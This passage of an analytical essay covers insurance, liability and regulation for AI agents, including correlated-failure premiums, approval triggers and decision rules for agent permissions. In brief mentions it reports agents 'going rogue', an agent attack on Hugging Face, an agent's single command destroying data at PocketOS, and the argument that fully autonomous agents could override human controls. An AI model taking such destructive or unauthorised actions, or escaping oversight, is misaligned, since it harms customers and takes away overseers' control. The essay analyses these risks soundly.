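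Some insurers have written their own exclusions. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes one from Berkley that applies to AI use "by any person or entity", so a company could lose cover because of a supplier's agent. Philadelphia Insurance and Hamilton Select have drafted narrower exclusions for professional services. Courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, so they may not enforce a very broad definition of AI.

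*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers in August as preparing to exclude AI risk. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked their cover.

Cyber insurance is different in that AI exclusions are still uncommon. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that agents have raised new questions for insurers that spent years defining what counts as a hack. The law firm Stewarts examined the attack on Hugging Face in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) and concluded that a victim's cyber policy may well pay, since such policies usually cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible.

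The company operating the attacking agent has weaker coverage than the victim. Its cyber policy may cover claims by outsiders only if the event counts as a "system failure", and its professional liability policy will generally require a wrongful act by the company. The victim's insurer may therefore pay while the company's does not, which compensates the victim but gives the company no added reason to be careful.

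A few insurers sell cover for AI. Hindustan Times lists the reinsurer Munich Re, which covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and two specialists with links to the Lloyd's of London market, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Testudo. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, says the largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover that nobody offers. Some people in the industry have called for a government backstop. Insurers often test a system in simulation before setting the terms, which gives the buyer an outside check, although these tests, like any others, can miss rare failures.

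This insurance is expensive when many firms can have a failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. Expected claims are $10 million a year, or $10,000 per firm. If the failures are independent, the insurer can meet its claims in almost any year with $20 million. If a single faulty model could make every firm claim in the same year, the insurer needs $1 billion. Investors who want an 8% return on that money would expect $80 million a year, which raises each firm's premium from $10,000 to $90,000, although its expected loss is still $10,000.

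The insurer also has almost no record from which to estimate the chance of a shared failure. After three years without one, the yearly chance could still plausibly be as high as 63%, by the exact version of the rule of three. Even after 20 years, it could be as high as about 14%. Car insurers learn from thousands of separate accidents every year, but a failure that hits every client at once counts as one event.

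### Rules on agents' access

Governments can also require precautions directly. A safety rule works even on a firm with few assets, but Shavell points out that its value depends on how well the regulator can write it. It also doesn't make a firm pay for the harm that remains. Suppose the agent in the first example gained only $120,000 a year and the law required the tighter permissions. The firm would still be $68,000 ahead after paying for those permissions and its expected liability. But with the customers' expected losses of $100,000 included, the agent would do more harm than good.

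Singapore's framework for agentic AI is one of the most specific sets of rules. Bengio and colleagues explain that it calls on organisations to define when a person must approve an action. It names four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. These triggers address the actions that can do the most damage, but someone still has to classify those actions correctly and read the approval requests.

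The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Mondaq reports that the EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 for most standalone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Meanwhile, Italy has made it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk system if this endangers life or safety. Criminal penalties can deter managers whose firm has little money to lose, but Italy's won't apply to the many office agents that don't count as high-risk.

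### Three decision rules

Whatever the law requires, a company has to decide which agents to use. It could accept any agent whose expected gain exceeds its expected loss. It could also cap expected shortfall, the average loss in an agent's worst tasks, or refuse any agent that can take an irreversible action without approval.

These rules can give different answers for the same job. Suppose a company can set up its record-merging agent in four ways, each with a gain of $20 per task before losses:

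- Free deletion: the agent can permanently delete records, and 1 task in 200,000 causes a $2 million loss.
- Approved deletion: a person must approve each deletion and stops half of the harmful ones.
- Free email: the agent can't delete anything, but it emails customers without approval, and 1 task in 1,000 causes a $200 loss.
- Merging only: the company can undo everything the agent does, but 1 task in 10 needs a repair costing $250.

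The company measures expected shortfall over the worst 1 in 10,000 tasks and limits it to $20,000:

| Set-up | Expected loss per task | Expected shortfall | Positive expected value | Shortfall limit | No unapproved irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free deletion | $10 | $100,000 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Approved deletion | $5 | $50,000 | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Free email | $0.20 | $200 | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
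| Merging only | $25 | $250 | Refuse | Accept | Accept |

Expected value is a sensible guide when the company can absorb any single loss and does enough tasks for the results to average out, but a poor one when a single $2 million loss would bankrupt it. The shortfall limit protects against such a loss, but the merging-only agent would also meet that limit, even though it loses money on average.

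Both rules need a failure rate that the company may be unable to measure, such as the 1 in 200,000 for free deletion. Both also depend on whose losses the company counts. If it counts only the $100,000 it would bear of the $2 million loss, its expected loss with free deletion falls to 50 cents per task and its expected shortfall to $5,000. The agent then satisfies both rules, although the total harm is unchanged.

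The ban on unapproved irreversible actions can be applied without knowing the failure rate, and it applies in the same way no matter who bears the loss. But it makes no distinction between a misdirected email and a deleted database, and it allows any action that a person approves, even by mistake.

A company can avoid most of these faults by combining the rules. It could require approval only for irreversible actions that might cost more than, say, $1,000, then apply the shortfall limit, and then check the expected value, counting everyone's losses at each step. Only the free-email agent would pass, and only if the company could be sure that no email would cost more than $1,000. A fixed template with no private data would help, but the company couldn't be sure if the agent could write anything to anyone.

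### Arguments about autonomy and delay

Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents, arguing that a system with complete freedom to write and run code could override the controls people use to limit it. They favour semi-autonomous agents, whose risks depend on how much control people keep and how complex the tasks are. Their review of products and earlier research supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy but doesn't measure by how much. Their proposal would also leave much asymmetric harm unaddressed, since an agent limited to a few fixed functions can still destroy a database if one of those functions deletes data.

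Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row, mainly to prevent human extinction or another irreversible global catastrophe. Some existing rules depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model, but agents can become more capable by using more computation after training. Osogami therefore proposes regulating the sequence of actions, which is easier to observe than the state of the world. In the simplest version, if experience shows that every sequence of up to 99 actions has very low risk, regulators could allow 100.

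Osogami assumes that single actions are harmless because people can identify and exclude the dangerous ones in advance. That assumption is the weak point for an office agent, since one command did the damage at PocketOS. Experience also can't cover every sequence. An agent with ten possible actions has 10^99 possible sequences of 99 steps, so regulators would have to judge which untested sequences were similar enough to tested ones. A limit on sequence length would still reduce risk, because each extra action is another chance to do harm. It would also require people to check the agent regularly, though it couldn't replace limits on access.

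Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the Princeton reliability study, are less worried about rapid adoption. They expect unreliability to slow it and resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and repair failures, to limit the damage. Their argument is most convincing where the company that adopts an agent also pays for its failures. The firm worth $1 million has little reason to wait for a more reliable agent when its customers would bear $49 million of the loss. Resilience also helps less with irreversible harm.

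Delaying an agent for a year also costs a company the $250,000 it would have gained. With a possible loss of $2 million, the delay pays off on average only if the chance of that loss is above 12.5% a year. But the company can often reduce the agent's access instead of waiting. In the earlier example, strict limits stopped 18% of tasks, so the company would keep most of the gain.

People without AI can also cause very large losses, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) illustrates. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These cases are a good reason not to demand zero failures from agents. They are a weaker reason to give agents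 broad access, because the losses came from powerful access and failed controls, which would be just as dangerous with an agent.

The same review warns that developers have conflicting incentives when they write the safety case, the argument and evidence that their own system is safe enough to use. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent should therefore look for outside evidence as well as the developer's assurances.

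A report by Bengio and colleagues lists several unsolved problems. Test results still don't match how reliable agents are in real use, and defences against prompt injection need more work. Researchers also lack good ways to test many agents working together, or to verify oversight when one AI system supervises another. Governments are still working out how to keep human control meaningful as agents become more autonomous.

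They also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. The firm worth $1 million could already prevent four-fifths of its expected harm for $50,000 a year, but under strict liability alone, doing so would save it only $8,000.
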